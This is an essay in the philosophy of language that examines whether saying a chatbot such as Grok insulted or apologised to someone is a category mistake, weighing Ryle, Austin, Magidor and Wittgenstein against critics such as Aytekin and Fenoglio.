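# Is it a category mistake to say that a language model means something or insults someone?

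## The charge and the steps of its argument

To make a category mistake is to describe a thing in terms that apply only to things of a different kind. "The number two is blue" is a stock example. Numbers are not the sort of thing that has a colour, so nobody needs to inspect the number two before rejecting the sentence. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the term famous in 1949, in a book about the mind. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, produce fluent prose, and people describe the results in the words they use for one another. They say that a chatbot apologised, or that it insulted a minister and meant every word. Some philosophers and commentators now charge that such descriptions are category mistakes.

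A. Bilal Aytekin, a legal researcher with a project on the EU's AI Act at the University of Surrey, makes the charge plainly about insults in two blog posts from September 2025, titled *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*. A Turkish court had by then blocked access to Grok over remarks about the country's president. Aytekin grants that a model can generate "semantically insulting language" but argues that it cannot insult anyone, because insulting requires three attributes that "current AI systems lack". The first is intention, which Aytekin treats as a compound of belief, desire and value directed at causing offence. The second is understanding of what the words mean and of the social weight they carry. The third is consciousness, since a genuine insult comes from felt anger or contempt. Anyone who takes the output for a genuine insult therefore "risks a category mistake, in Gilbert Ryle's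 sense", by ascribing personhood, purpose and moral agency to a computational tool.

In the second post, Aytekin argues that people may still rightly take offence. A slur hurts whoever reads it, regardless of what produced it. It can also be evidence of prejudice in the model's training texts, or the work of a user attacking someone through the chatbot. Aytekin holds that readers should not be offended by the AI, but are right to be offended by what its output represents, which includes "a failure of data, a failure of design".

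Journalists have made much the same argument about apologies. When news outlets reported around the turn of 2026 that Grok had apologised for images it generated, Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) replied that Grok "cannot apologize" and merely produces plausible text on request. Parker Molloy, in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, denied that Grok is "capable of speech acts". The computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio gives a more scholarly version in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which argues that talk of machine agency, hallucination and sentience rests on a single category mistake, and bases the argument on social standing instead of intention.

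The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Insulting someone is a communicative act: something done in saying something, as asserting and apologising are.
2. Only a performer of a certain kind can carry out such acts.
3. A language model is not of that kind, since it only continues or reflects text.
4. So "the model insulted the minister" is a mistake of category and not just an error of fact.

Someone can dispute each step separately. They may deny that insulting is a communicative act, hold that the requirements for performing such an act are weaker than those in the argument, or hold that a chatbot does more than continue text. They may also accept the first three steps but reject the fourth, arguing that the first three show only that the sentence is untrue, not that it is a category mistake.

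### Words, acts and effects

The vocabulary for the first step comes from J. L. Austin, a contemporary of Ryle's at Oxford. In *How To Do Things with Words*, lectures published in 1962, Austin distinguished three acts a person performs in speaking. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "Shoot her!", with "her" referring to a particular woman. His locutionary act is saying those words with that meaning, his illocutionary act is urging the hearer to shoot her, and his perlocutionary act, if he succeeds, is persuading the hearer to do it.

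The three can easily vary separately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* points out, a person can promise to be home for dinner and later merely state it, which is a different act with the same content. A warning that the ice is thin may keep one hearer off it and tempt another onto it. Communicative acts are what Austin called illocutionary acts. He added that they need uptake, meaning that the hearer recognizes what act the utterance is meant to be, so a speaker whom nobody hears has not warned anybody.

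Aytekin holds that the words are insulting and really affect the reader, but that the language model performs no illocutionary act.

Whether insulting is an illocutionary act is less settled than the charge assumes. Austin called it "a conventional procedure, and indeed primarily a verbal one", which favours step 1. But he also noticed that a speaker can reprimand someone by saying "I reprimand you", yet cannot insult someone by saying "I insult you". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines a speech act as a type of act that one can perform by meaning, in speaking or gesturing, that one is doing so. This definition includes promising and asserting, but the entry expressly excludes insulting, along with convincing and whispering. Insulting might then belong with humiliating and upsetting, which Austin classed as effects. Such effects need no special kind of cause, since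 even a fall on the ice can humiliate a person. If an insult is an effect in this sense, a chatbot's reply may insult a minister without anyone or anything intending it, and the argument fails at step 1.

### What the performer must be like

Aytekin's three requirements for insulting someone are not equally plausible. Requiring felt contempt looks too strong, because people can insult others without feeling it. Austin held that someone who says "I congratulate you" while privately annoyed has still congratulated the other person, though insincerely. By the same reasoning, a debater who calls an opponent a fool purely as a tactic, feeling nothing, has insulted the opponent.

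Intention is the better candidate. Aytekin cites Austin for the view that an utterance gets its meaning from the speaker's intention and the uptake it secures. But Austin gives intention a smaller role. He wrote that an illocutionary act is constituted "not by intention or by fact, essentially but by convention", and that a judge who hears what was said should be able to decide which illocutionary act was performed. The philosopher Paul Grice's notion of speaker meaning is a more promising source. Speaker meaning is what someone means by an utterance or gesture, as opposed to what an expression means in the language. Someone who looks at a watch may only want to know the time, or may be trying to indicate to a companion that they should leave. Only the second is a case of speaker meaning. If speaker meaning is part of every communicative act, then something that means nothing by its words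 performs no such acts.

The encyclopedia entry that builds speech acts on Grice's notion does not count insulting as a speech act. Austin does count it as one, but he does not make intention essential. Neither source therefore supports both of the first two steps, and a defender of the charge needs a single account of insult that does.

Austin does allow that some attempted acts fail because the "performer" or the object is of the wrong kind, as when someone appoints a horse as consul. He also holds that a monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has not uttered a word, let alone given an order. But he doesn't say in either remark what the right kind of performer is, so step 2 has to supply that account.

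Fenoglio supports step 2 without looking inside the machine, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, to assert something is to undertake a commitment that others may challenge. A speaker who cannot defend the commitment loses the entitlement to it and bears the consequences. Fenoglio argues that models produce sentences for people to assess within this practice, but only the people are accountable. This accountability is a social standing rather than an ability, so no test of a model's behaviour could show that the model has it, and advances in AI do not threaten step 2. But the argument then depends on how people treat chatbots, and people already challenge a chatbot's answers and receive corrections and retractions in return. Fenoglio has to hold that these exchanges do not hold the chatbot to account, and the reason has to be that it bears no consequences.

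### How a chatbot produces a reply

The third step is a claim about how a chatbot works. A chatbot is built around a trained function, the bare model, which takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. In symbols, the function gives p(next token | text so far). Ordinary software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete.

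The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, divides into two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, developers change how the model behaves by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, in many cases according to what human judges prefer. The trained model is one component of a larger system, and "chatbot" is the right word for the whole system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

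When a user types a question into a typical chatbot, the bare model receives a text that begins with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and continues with the conversation up to and including that question. A few lines in the system prompt can greatly change the model's replies. In July 2025, Grok produced replies that its maker, xAI, had not wanted, and the company traced them to a handful of instructions. One of these, in the company statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

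Suppose the text so far ends with "The minister is a". A model that has only been pre-trained will give "liar" some probability, because similar sentences occur in its training data. Post-training may reduce that probability almost to zero. An instruction to be blunt in the system prompt, or a user's request for a comic roast, may raise it again.

The reflection premise is the claim that a language model only gives back what users or training texts put into it. Aytekin's version relies heavily on pre-training. Aytekin writes that models are "statistical engines" whose objective is to minimise prediction error, and that this objective has nothing to do with forming an intention. In support, Aytekin cites Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 description of language models as "stochastic parrots". This account leaves out post-training, the second stage of a present-day chatbot's training, in which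 developers reward replies for pleasing a judge or getting a sum right rather than for resembling existing text. Aytekin's point about prediction error therefore cannot show that a system trained this way has no purposes, though it would take a further argument to show that it has them.

The premise also contains two different claims, and both appear in Aytekin's second post. In one passage, the AI is a mirror that shows the prejudices of the society whose texts it learned from. In another, it is a tool, and the insult comes "through it" from a malicious user. If the AI is a tool, the case contains an ordinary insult by a user who had this minister in mind. If it is only a mirror, the insult comes from millions of writers, none of whom had the minister in mind, and it is much less clear that anyone has insulted the minister.

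### From "cannot" to "category mistake"

If we grant the first three steps, it follows that no language model has ever insulted a minister. The fourth step is a stronger claim, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A person who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in her sleep has promised nothing, because she lacks, for the moment, the intention and awareness that Aytekin finds missing in models. But a listener who reports that she promised has made a factual error, which someone could correct by pointing out that she was asleep. So the absence of intention does not by itself turn a false attribution into a category mistake. Defenders of the charge have to add that the sleeper is the sort of thing that can promise and that a model is not. Austin drew a similar line between mere incapacity and a performer or object of the wrong kind, and called the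 distinction "roughish and vanishing".

Aytekin's own wording makes the addition harder, because later systems might have the attributes that current systems lack, whereas the number two will never be blue. The second post also borrows an idea from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who proposed in 2004 that an artificial system can count as an agent, even a moral one, at a suitable level of description, provided it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. Aytekin uses the idea to hold that ethics applies to chatbots while denying that they can insult. But if whether something counts as an agent can vary with the level of description, the boundary that the fourth step relies on is not very firm.

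Fenoglio has a stronger case here, because Fenoglio says the asymmetry between people and models holds however capable the models become. But Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems might come to occupy the required position under future institutions. If they might, new institutions could make "the model insulted her" true, which counts against treating it as the same kind of mistake as calling a number blue.

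Much of the case against treating chatbots' words as acts does not depend on the fourth step. The philosophical paper *Beyond Bullshit* argues that an apology requires an agent with certain capacities, and that chatbots lack them and so can offer only rote apologies. Someone who argues this way must say which capacity is missing and must look again when the systems change. Someone who alleges a category mistake has more to prove, because they claim that no discovery about what the systems can do would make it true that a language model means something or insults someone.

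## What a category mistake is and how to test for one

Ryle explained the term "category mistake" mainly through examples, which are of two rather different kinds.

### From the university to "Saturday is in bed"

Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, describes a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices and then asks where the university is. He expects one more institution, but the university is the way the things he has seen fit together. A child makes the same mistake after watching the battalions, batteries and squadrons of a division march past and asking when the division will appear. A foreigner at a cricket match, who can already pick out the bowlers, batsmen and fielders, asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players bowl, bat and field,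 rather than an extra task that one of them performs.

These people don't know how to use a concept, and this shows in what they expect to find next, though nothing they have said is nonsense. Ryle was more interested in people who use a concept well in daily life but put it in the wrong category when they theorise. John Doe, for example, can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer. But if he thinks of him as a fellow citizen, he will wonder why they never meet, and may conclude that the man is a kind of ghost. Ryle thought that philosophers who treat the mind as a thing alongside the body make a mistake of this sort.

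Eleven years before that book, Ryle (1938), in *Categories*, started from single sentences. Any noun or pronoun can grammatically fill the gap in the frame "... is in bed", so "Saturday is in bed" is grammatical. Yet it is absurd, and Ryle held that absurd sentences of this kind are neither true nor false. He used the example to build a test in which two things belong to different types if one of them completes some frame sensibly and the other completes it absurdly. Ryle and Saturday differ in type because "Ryle is in bed" makes sense and "Saturday is in bed" does not.

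Ryle's test produces too many categories. J. J. C. Smart objected in 1953 that "The seat of the chair is hard" makes sense, but "The seat of the table is hard" sounded like nonsense to him. By Ryle's test, chairs and tables would then belong to different categories. Smart's example is debatable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes* has better ones. For example, Hebrew has a verb for putting on socks that sounds absurd with any other garment, so the test would put socks and shoes in different categories. Ryle ends his article by asking what the tests of absurdity are, and leaves the question open.

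Ryle wanted such a test because nobody has to solve a puzzle that rests on a category mistake. Bertrand Russell had dealt with paradoxes about sets being members of themselves by ruling that the sentences stating them are meaningless, and Ryle hoped to treat other philosophical puzzles the same way. It is attractive to call talk of insulting chatbots a category mistake for the same reason. If the charge is right, nobody needs to investigate whether Grok had a hostile intention.

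### Why no definition has held up

Ofra Magidor's *Category Mistakes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with a typical dictionary definition: the error of giving something a quality or action that "can only properly be assigned to things of another category". Whether this definition works depends on what "properly" means. If it means "truly", the definition covers far too much. "Two is odd" would count as a category mistake because it gives the number two a quality that only things of another category, the odd numbers, truly have, but the sentence is just false. If "properly" means "grammatically", the definition wrongly includes grammatical errors such as "the boys eats".

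Critics of chatbot talk often argue the way the dictionary suggests. They say that only people can properly insult anyone and Grok is not a person, so whoever says that Grok insulted the minister has made a category mistake. If "properly" means "truly", this argument shows only that "Grok insulted the minister" is false. A sentence can even be impossible without being a category mistake, as "Two is odd" is. So even a proof that no language model could possibly insult anyone would leave open whether it is a category mistake to say that one did.

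Magidor and most others in the debate lack a definition of category mistakes, so they identify them by example, as sentences that sound wrong in the way that "The number two is blue" does. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what is wrong with these sentences.

### Five accounts of the defect

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky took "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to be grammatical but meaningless, and in 1965 he argued that such sentences are ungrammatical. On the later theory, nouns carry features such as "animate" or "abstract", and verbs require subjects with certain features. "Admire" requires an animate subject, so "Sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of syntax. Chomsky's best argument was that grammar needs these features anyway, because English speakers say "the boy who" and "the book which", not "the boy which" and "the book who". But the features would have to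 be very specific. Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes that sounds absurd with dates, so its grammar would need a feature for being a grape. Another problem is that "John said that the number two is green" is a good sentence, whereas a jumble of words stays ungrammatical after "John said that".

Most linguists still seem to prefer Chomsky's earlier view, that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. It fits the common reaction that they make no sense. It would also supply the missing definition, because category mistakes would plausibly be the only grammatical sentences without a meaning. The main objection is that a sentence can be a category mistake and still have a meaning. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is unremarkable if the speaker is thinking about a pen and a category mistake if the speaker is thinking about the number two, but the words mean the same in both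 cases. Metaphor raises another problem. On Grice's account, a hearer works out what a critic means by "The poem is pregnant" from the sentence's literal meaning, so it must have one.

A more cautious view is that these sentences have a meaning but no truth value. James Shaw defends it with an example. Suppose Bob's yard contains some trees and a pile of loose planks. Hearers take "Bob burned everything in the yard" to include the planks, but they take "Bob uprooted everything in the yard and burned it" to cover only the trees. Shaw argues that hearers look for an interpretation that gives the sentence a truth value, and "Bob uprooted the planks" has none. Mankowitz replied with an example in which Xerxes untangles the cables on his desk and puts them away but leaves the books and papers. "Xerxes untangled and put away everything on his desk" seems false, yet on Shaw's explanation hearers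 should take "everything" to cover only the cables, since books and papers can't be untangled, and so judge the sentence true.

The more serious objection is a logical one, from Timothy Williamson. Two principles seem basic to truth and falsity:

- The proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*.
- The proposition that *p* is false if and only if not *p*.

Suppose that the proposition that two is blue is neither true nor false. It is not true, so by the first principle two is not blue. It is not false, so by the second principle it is not the case that two is not blue. These conclusions contradict each other. Defenders can give up the principles, and some philosophers think that paradoxes such as "This sentence is false" force everyone to do so anyway. But the oddness of "The number two is blue" alone looks like a poor reason to revise the theory of truth.

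Arthur Prior and W. V. O. Quine avoided the difficulty by holding that category mistakes are meaningful, and Prior defended the view that they are false. In 1954, Prior complained that anyone who held this view had to count as a heretic. In 1960, Quine attributed the orthodox view that they are meaningless to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Calling the sentences false needs no special theory of meaning and requires no change to logic, but it doesn't explain why they sound so strange. "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously false, and nobody is tempted to call it meaningless. Grice's rules of conversation explain some of the strangeness. Speakers should not say what they believe to be false, which rules out "The number two is blue", and they should be informative, which rules out "The number two isn't blue". But neither rule excludes "Either the temperature in London is green or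 it is zero degrees", which sounds odd in the same way even though its truth depends on the actual temperature.

Magidor's own account is based on presupposition. Someone who says "George stopped smoking" or "George didn't stop smoking" treats it as already agreed that George used to smoke, so both remarks are odd among people who know that he never smoked. Magidor argues that "is blue" likewise presupposes that its subject has a colour. This explains why "The number two isn't blue" is as odd as "The number two is blue". It also explains why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is blue" is much less odd, since the first half supplies that presupposition. On this account, a category mistake is still meaningful and still true or false, but it is odd because the speaker assumes something that the hearers don't accept.

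What sounds like a category mistake therefore varies with what people take for granted. "The priest is pregnant" can sound like one to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to others. Magidor (2016), in *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, adds that "Space-time is curved" would plausibly have sounded like a category mistake before the theory of relativity, although it was true all along. Oddness also comes in degrees. Saying that a rock is thinking about relativity sounds less odd than saying that a number is, because hearers find it easier to play along with the assumption that a rock can think.

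The main objection to the presuppositional account is that it makes category mistakes too much like other failed presuppositions. "The king of France is bald" also presupposes something false, but it isn't absurd in the way "Saturday is in bed" is. Libert thinks this is a reason to reject the account. Magidor accepts that the account has trouble saying what is distinctive about category mistakes. But it handles negation and "if" better than its rivals do, and those constructions matter most for the charge of a category mistake.

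Defenders of presupposition also disagree about what words presuppose. Nicholas Asher thinks words presuppose very general types, so that "is green" requires a physical object. Magidor thinks they presuppose something narrower, such as having a colour. Magidor imagines a mathematician who explains that polynomials, as well as numbers, can be prime, and then calls a particular polynomial prime. Nobody finds the remark odd, though everyone knows that a polynomial is not a number. If Asher is right, "insulted" might presuppose that its subject is a person, which would exclude chatbots. If Magidor is right, it presupposes something more like the ability to insult, which hearers could grant to a chatbot without taking it for a person.

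### Grok beside the number two

One reading of the charge, the anomaly reading, is that "Grok insulted the minister" is defective in the same way as "The number two is blue." Linguistic tests can provide direct evidence for or against this reading.

"Grok insulted the minister" doesn't sound absurd in the way that "The number two is blue" does. Newspaper readers accept the first sentence without puzzlement. They know that a rude reply about the minister would support it, and they might ask to see the reply. Nobody asks for evidence that the number two is blue. The verb "insulted" does restrict its subject, since "Saturday insulted the minister" is as absurd as Ryle's examples, but Grok seems to be a kind of subject the verb allows.

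A defender of the anomaly reading can answer that people hear nothing odd because they wrongly assume that chatbots can do such things. Magidor's account allows for this. If Jane is thinking of the number two, but everyone believes that she is thinking of a table, then "What Jane is thinking of is green" will sound fine. So even if it sounds normal to say that Grok insulted someone, that doesn't prove that Grok can insult people. But the anomaly reading is left with little evidence, because philosophers identify category mistakes by their oddness.

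Reported speech is less useful for telling the two sentences apart, because "She said that the number two is blue" and "She said that Grok insulted the minister" are both acceptable. At most, the test shows that a newspaper can report the minister's complaint without making a category mistake, whether or not the complaint contains one.

Adding context gives a better test. Suppose someone says, "The thing John just mentioned is green," and then adds that John mentioned the number two. The addition makes the whole speech absurd. Now suppose someone says, "The author of that reply insulted the minister," and adds that the author was Grok. Some hearers will be surprised and some will object that Grok is not really an author, but most will treat the addition as information. To people who firmly believe that chatbots perform no acts, the second speech may sound nearly as bad as the first. On Magidor's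 account, that would show what those people take for granted. Such assumptions can be mistaken, as when people took it for granted that space-time was not the sort of thing that could be curved.

Another test, from Ryle, is to join two phrases with "and". "She came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair" is a joke because the two phrases are of different types. "A columnist and Grok both insulted the minister" doesn't sound like a joke of that kind.

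### The trouble with the denial

Negation is a bigger problem for the anomaly reading than any of these tests. Anyone who thinks that "The number two is blue" is meaningless, or has no truth value, must think the same of "The number two isn't blue". So if "Grok insulted the minister" has that defect, "Grok did not insult the minister" has it too. Ryle treated assertion and denial alike. The Home Office and the Church of England are institutions and can have dealings with each other. The British Constitution is not another institution, so on Ryle's view nobody can assert or deny that it has dealings with them. A critic who followed him would refuse to say either that Grok insulted the minister or that it didn't.

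Critics of chatbot talk deny that a language model insults anyone, rather than refusing to call the claim true or false. Aytekin, in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, writes that when a language model produces an insult this "is not an intentional act", and gives reasons for thinking the denial true. Some of the critics' other remarks are safer. "Grok cannot apologize" resembles "Numbers have no colour", which is a sensible thing to say. But people who make the general remark usually also want to conclude that Grok did not apologise, or did not insult the minister, on a particular day.

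They can reply that speakers sometimes use "not" to reject a choice of words, which linguists call metalinguistic negation. Someone who says "Jill is not happy, she is elated!" agrees that Jill is in good spirits but objects to "happy" as too weak. "Two isn't blue, numbers have no colour" might likewise be a refusal to use colour words about numbers, and "Grok didn't insult anyone, it's a language model" might be a refusal to use the vocabulary of insult about software. Magidor also observes that "The number two does not have the property of being green" sounds much better than "The number two isn't green", so there seems to be a way to deny a category mistake without repeating it.

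The reply has a drawback, as a debate about statues shows. Some philosophers argue that a statue and the lump of clay that composes it are different things, because the statue is Romanesque and the lump is not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Magidor points out that if someone who says "The lump is not Romanesque" is merely rejecting a way of talking about lumps, they haven't shown that the lump lacks any property the statue has, so the argument fails. Similarly, a critic who merely rejects the word "insulted" hasn't yet shown that Grok's reply lacks anything a columnist's insult has.

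It is also doubtful that the denial always works this way. Almotahari argues that "not" can reject a choice of words only where its ordinary sense would produce a contradiction. In Jill's case it would, since nobody can be elated without being happy. But "Grok did not insult the minister, the user did" contains no contradiction, so by Almotahari's rule the "not" is ordinary, and the speaker is claiming that the user insulted the minister and Grok did not. By the same rule, "Two isn't blue, numbers have no colour" is an ordinary denial too. A defender of the metalinguistic reading could answer that two statements conflict whenever they cannot both be true, and that a statement without a truth value cannot be true alongside anything. This answer works only for someone who accepts statements without truth values and has an answer to Williamson's argument.

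If category mistakes are false, as Prior held, or can be false while also sounding odd, as Magidor holds, then their denials are true and critics may assert them. But a critic who takes this view is claiming that "Grok insulted the minister" is false. Calling it a category mistake then adds only that the sentence sounds odd, and to most people it sounds normal.

### Three readings of the charge

Defenders of the anomaly reading can also use Ryle's distinction between obvious and insidious absurdities. Nobody says "Saturday is in bed" except as deliberate nonsense, but "I am now lying" seems sensible until one asks whether it is true. Perhaps "Grok insulted the minister" is insidious in this way. To show that, a critic would have to derive a contradiction, or something equally absurd, from the supposition that Grok insulted her. Listing questions that sound strange, such as whether Grok regrets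 it, isn't enough. That question can be answered "no", whereas nobody can say where the Average Taxpayer lives.

On the wrong-kind reading, "Grok insulted the minister" makes sense, but the people who say it misplace the concept of insult, as the visitor to Oxford misplaced the concept of a university. None of the tests above can refute this reading. Ryle said that his argument would not show either half of an improper conjunction to be absurd in itself. In one of his examples, a shopper claims to have bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. Each part of the claim makes sense, but the shopper wrongly counts the pair as a third purchase. Similarly, if a user asks Grok for abuse about the minister and posts the result, someone who says that the user insulted her and Grok also insulted her may be counting one insult twice.

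A critic who takes this line has to say where the concept of insult does belong and what mistake people make by applying it elsewhere. The visitor showed his mistake by looking for another building. Someone who expected Grok to bear the minister a grudge might be making a comparable mistake. But many people who say that Grok insulted the minister don't expect that, and it is hard to see what mistake they are making. The wrong-kind reading also supports the claim that Grok insulted nobody less than critics might hope. The visitor was wrong about what kind of thing the university is, but the university exists and he had been looking at it. Ryle remarked that tides, hopes and the average age of death can all be rising, in different senses of "rising". Likewise, if "insulted" has a different sense when people use it about chatbots, "Grok insulted the minister" may be true in that sense.

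The falsehood reading is the smallest claim, that Grok did not insult the minister. To establish it, a critic must name something that insulting requires and show that Grok lacks it, as Aytekin tries to do with intention, understanding and consciousness. Evidence about how chatbots work is then relevant, and the critic can't settle the question just by comparing Grok with the number two.

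## Ryle's view of speech and the earlier debate about thinking machines

People who call it a category mistake to say that a language model means something or insults someone borrow Ryle's term, but Ryle probably would not have agreed with them. He used the term against the idea that intelligent speech consists of audible words plus a hidden mental act. The common complaint that chatbots produce the words without the mental act relies on that idea.

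### One act or two

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacks what he calls the intellectualist legend, the view that anyone who acts intelligently first considers in private what to do and then does it. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks. Ryle thinks an intelligent act is only one thing, done in a particular manner. His example is a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after much rehearsal, and where the children can see him. The spectators applaud the skill in the tumble they see, not a second performance in the clown's head. For Ryle, a skill is a disposition, a readiness to act in certain ways when the occasion arises, and not an event, hidden or otherwise.

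Ryle's main argument against the legend is a regress. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the agent has first considered, intelligently, how to do it. People can also consider things well or badly. A man about to swim out to a drowning stranger would be considering badly if he thought of a recipe or a rule of logic. So his considering needs earlier considering to make it intelligent, which needs more in turn, and he could never start swimming. The same problem arises when he applies the maxim he has chosen, because maxims are general and he has to fit this one to the case. A soldier can accept everything Clausewitz wrote about strategy and still be a bad general. Ryle concludes that people must be able to act intelligently without performing another intelligent act first. He doesn't deny that they often plan what they are going to say.

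Ryle makes the same kind of argument about the will in his next chapter. If pulling a trigger is voluntary only because an inner act of willing caused it, one can ask whether that act of willing was voluntary. If it was, another act of willing must have caused it. If it wasn't, it is hard to see how it could make pulling the trigger voluntary.

### The missing intention

Aytekin's first reason for denying that a language model can insult anyone is that it lacks the intention. This could mean that when a columnist calls the minister a liar, an inner act of intending accompanies her words and makes them an insult, and that no such act accompanies Grok's. Ryle would reject this account of the columnist. Even if she says to herself, "I'll call her a liar," that is only another sentence, spoken silently. If the silent sentence needs a further act behind it to be about the minister, the regress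 has begun. If it doesn't, the critic has to explain why the printed sentence does. Ryle points out that people can babble in their heads as well as aloud, so saying words silently does not make them thought.

Ryle also objects on grounds of evidence. Readers of the column don't observe an inner act, so if that act made the difference, they could never know that any columnist had insulted anybody. In general, a person "could never tell the difference between a man and a Robot". Yet people told insults from accidents long before they had a theory of the mind, by looking at what someone said, to whom, and what the speaker did next.

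A defender of the charge has two good answers. One is that an intention is not an act but may be a state that causes the words. Nobody performs a state well or badly, so no regress begins. Cognitive psychologists generally explain behaviour by such inner states. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended the practice, admitted that "I am in trouble" if it is a mistake to answer Ryle's questions with mechanisms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*. But if an intention is a state that causes words, someone would have to investigate how Grok works to find out whether it has one, so this answer supports the falsehood reading at most.

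The other answer is that Aytekin's compound of belief, desire and value is itself a set of dispositions. Grok would then lack a wider pattern of behaviour around its words, rather than a hidden mental state behind them. A columnist who despises the minister, for example, will probably attack her again next week, refuse to shake her hand and enjoy her resignation. Ryle could accept all of this. But the claim that Grok lacks such dispositions is also a claim about conduct, so it would be refuted if Grok behaved differently.

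Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, objected that nobody can spell out Ryle's dispositions without circularity. Someone who knows the answer to a question is disposed to give it only if she wants to, and wanting to give the right answer disposes her to do so only if she knows it. Putnam concluded that psychological states depend on their relations to one another as well as to behaviour. This objection would be serious if Ryle had meant to define mental words in terms of behaviour, as his reputation as a behaviourist suggests, but Julia Tanney argues in a commentary printed with the 2009 edition of his book that he did not. Putnam's point still matters for insults, because calling the minister a liar shows contempt only if the speaker is not joking, acting a part or saying it for money, and each of those exceptions involves further states of mind.

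### Clocks, seals and winks

Other parts of Ryle's book support the charge better. Ryle notes that nobody calls a clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a well-drilled circus seal for performing its tricks faultlessly. People reserve the word for those who are responsible for the performance. A parrot might make the same remark as a wit, in the same situation, and get no credit for a sense of humour. Ryle writes that to be intelligent, one must apply standards and not merely satisfy them. A person shows this by being ready to notice and correct lapses, improve on successes and learn from other people's examples. Later in the chapter he contrasts training with drill, which produces habits in which each performance copies the one before. A trained person is still learning, so each performance can modify the next.

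By these signs, chatbots are not much like the seal. A chatbot with the right tools can write a program, run it, read the error message and rewrite the faulty line. If a user complains that a joke wasn't funny, it will tell a different one. But what it learns this way usually doesn't last. In a typical chatbot, the bare model's internal connections stay fixed after training, so a correction has an effect only while it remains in the text the model receives.

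Even a chatbot that passed all of Ryle's tests for intelligence might not be insulting anyone, just as a playwright can skillfully write a line of abuse without insulting anyone. Ryle's later work is a better guide to the difference between wording an insult and delivering one. Bernard Williams, in the London Review of Books' *Ryle Remembered*, explains that Ryle felt he had not worked out in *The Concept of Mind* how to describe the thinking of someone who sits in silence like Rodin's statue *Le Penseur*. In 1968 Ryle approached this question by distinguishing thin descriptions from thick ones. In his example, two boys contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at an accomplice. A third boy then copies the winker to make fun of him. A film would show the same movement three times, and "he contracted his eyelid" is a thin description of each.

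A thick description includes what the boy is trying to do. The wink can fail if the accomplice doesn't see it, doesn't know the code or misreads it, or if someone else spots it. The parody fails if nobody laughs. The twitch can't fail, because it was not an attempt at anything. Ryle insists that the winker is doing one thing with more conditions for success, rather than two things, moving an eyelid and signalling.

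"The minister is a liar" can likewise be a columnist's insult, a comedian's line in a roast or a sentence in a grammar exercise. A defender of the category-mistake charge can therefore say, on Ryle's principles, that people who report that Grok insulted the minister have noticed a thin likeness and given a thick description. This version of the charge is better than the one about the missing intention because it needs no hidden act. But it needs an account of what would count as failure. If the minister never hears of the column, the columnist's insult has failed, and the columnist may try again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does nothing to reach the minister. But an operator could give a chatbot a social media account and the task of provoking her, and it might then post a remark, look for a reaction and post a ruder one. The thick description therefore fits some set-ups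 better than others.

Ryle might well have denied that a particular reply was an insult, but he would have based this on what the chatbot did before and after it. He would have been more likely to accuse people of a category mistake if they searched a model's internal connections for the intention itself, as the visitor searched Oxford for the university. That would include critics who say they have looked inside and found no intention.

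### A coloured number and an opinion poll

Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a thinking machine to a coloured number before Ryle's book appeared. The comparison is in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his students at Cambridge in 1933 and 1934. He said that asking whether a machine could think was unlike asking, a century earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas. People who asked about the gas didn't know of a machine that could do it, whereas the sentence about a machine thinking "seems somehow nonsensical", as if someone had asked, "Has the number 3 a colour?"

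This is the anomaly reading, applied to thinking instead of insults. Wittgenstein was reporting how a sentence struck him, and such impressions depend on what hearers take for granted. He also had no simple theory that would exclude machines. Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* quotes a 1930 notebook entry in which Wittgenstein wrote that "Thinking is the use of symbols". Wittgenstein was as hostile as Ryle to the idea that thinking is a private process behind the symbols.

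His *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives more of a reason. According to section 281, one can say that something sees, is deaf or has sensations only if it is a human being or "resembles (behaves like) a living human being". The words in brackets make behaviour the test, and chatbots pass part of it. They answer, object and apologise in writing much as people do, but they don't flinch, and most have no face. Those differences matter a great deal for sensation and perception, which are the subject of section 281. People insult each other mainly with words, however, so for insults a likeness in the use of words ought to count for more. In section 282, Wittgenstein imagines someone objecting that a pot in a fairy tale can see and hear. He agrees, but adds that it can also talk. He could treat talking pots as a matter for fairy tales, but software now talks, and anyone who uses section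 281 against it has to say which further resemblances are missing and why an insult requires them.

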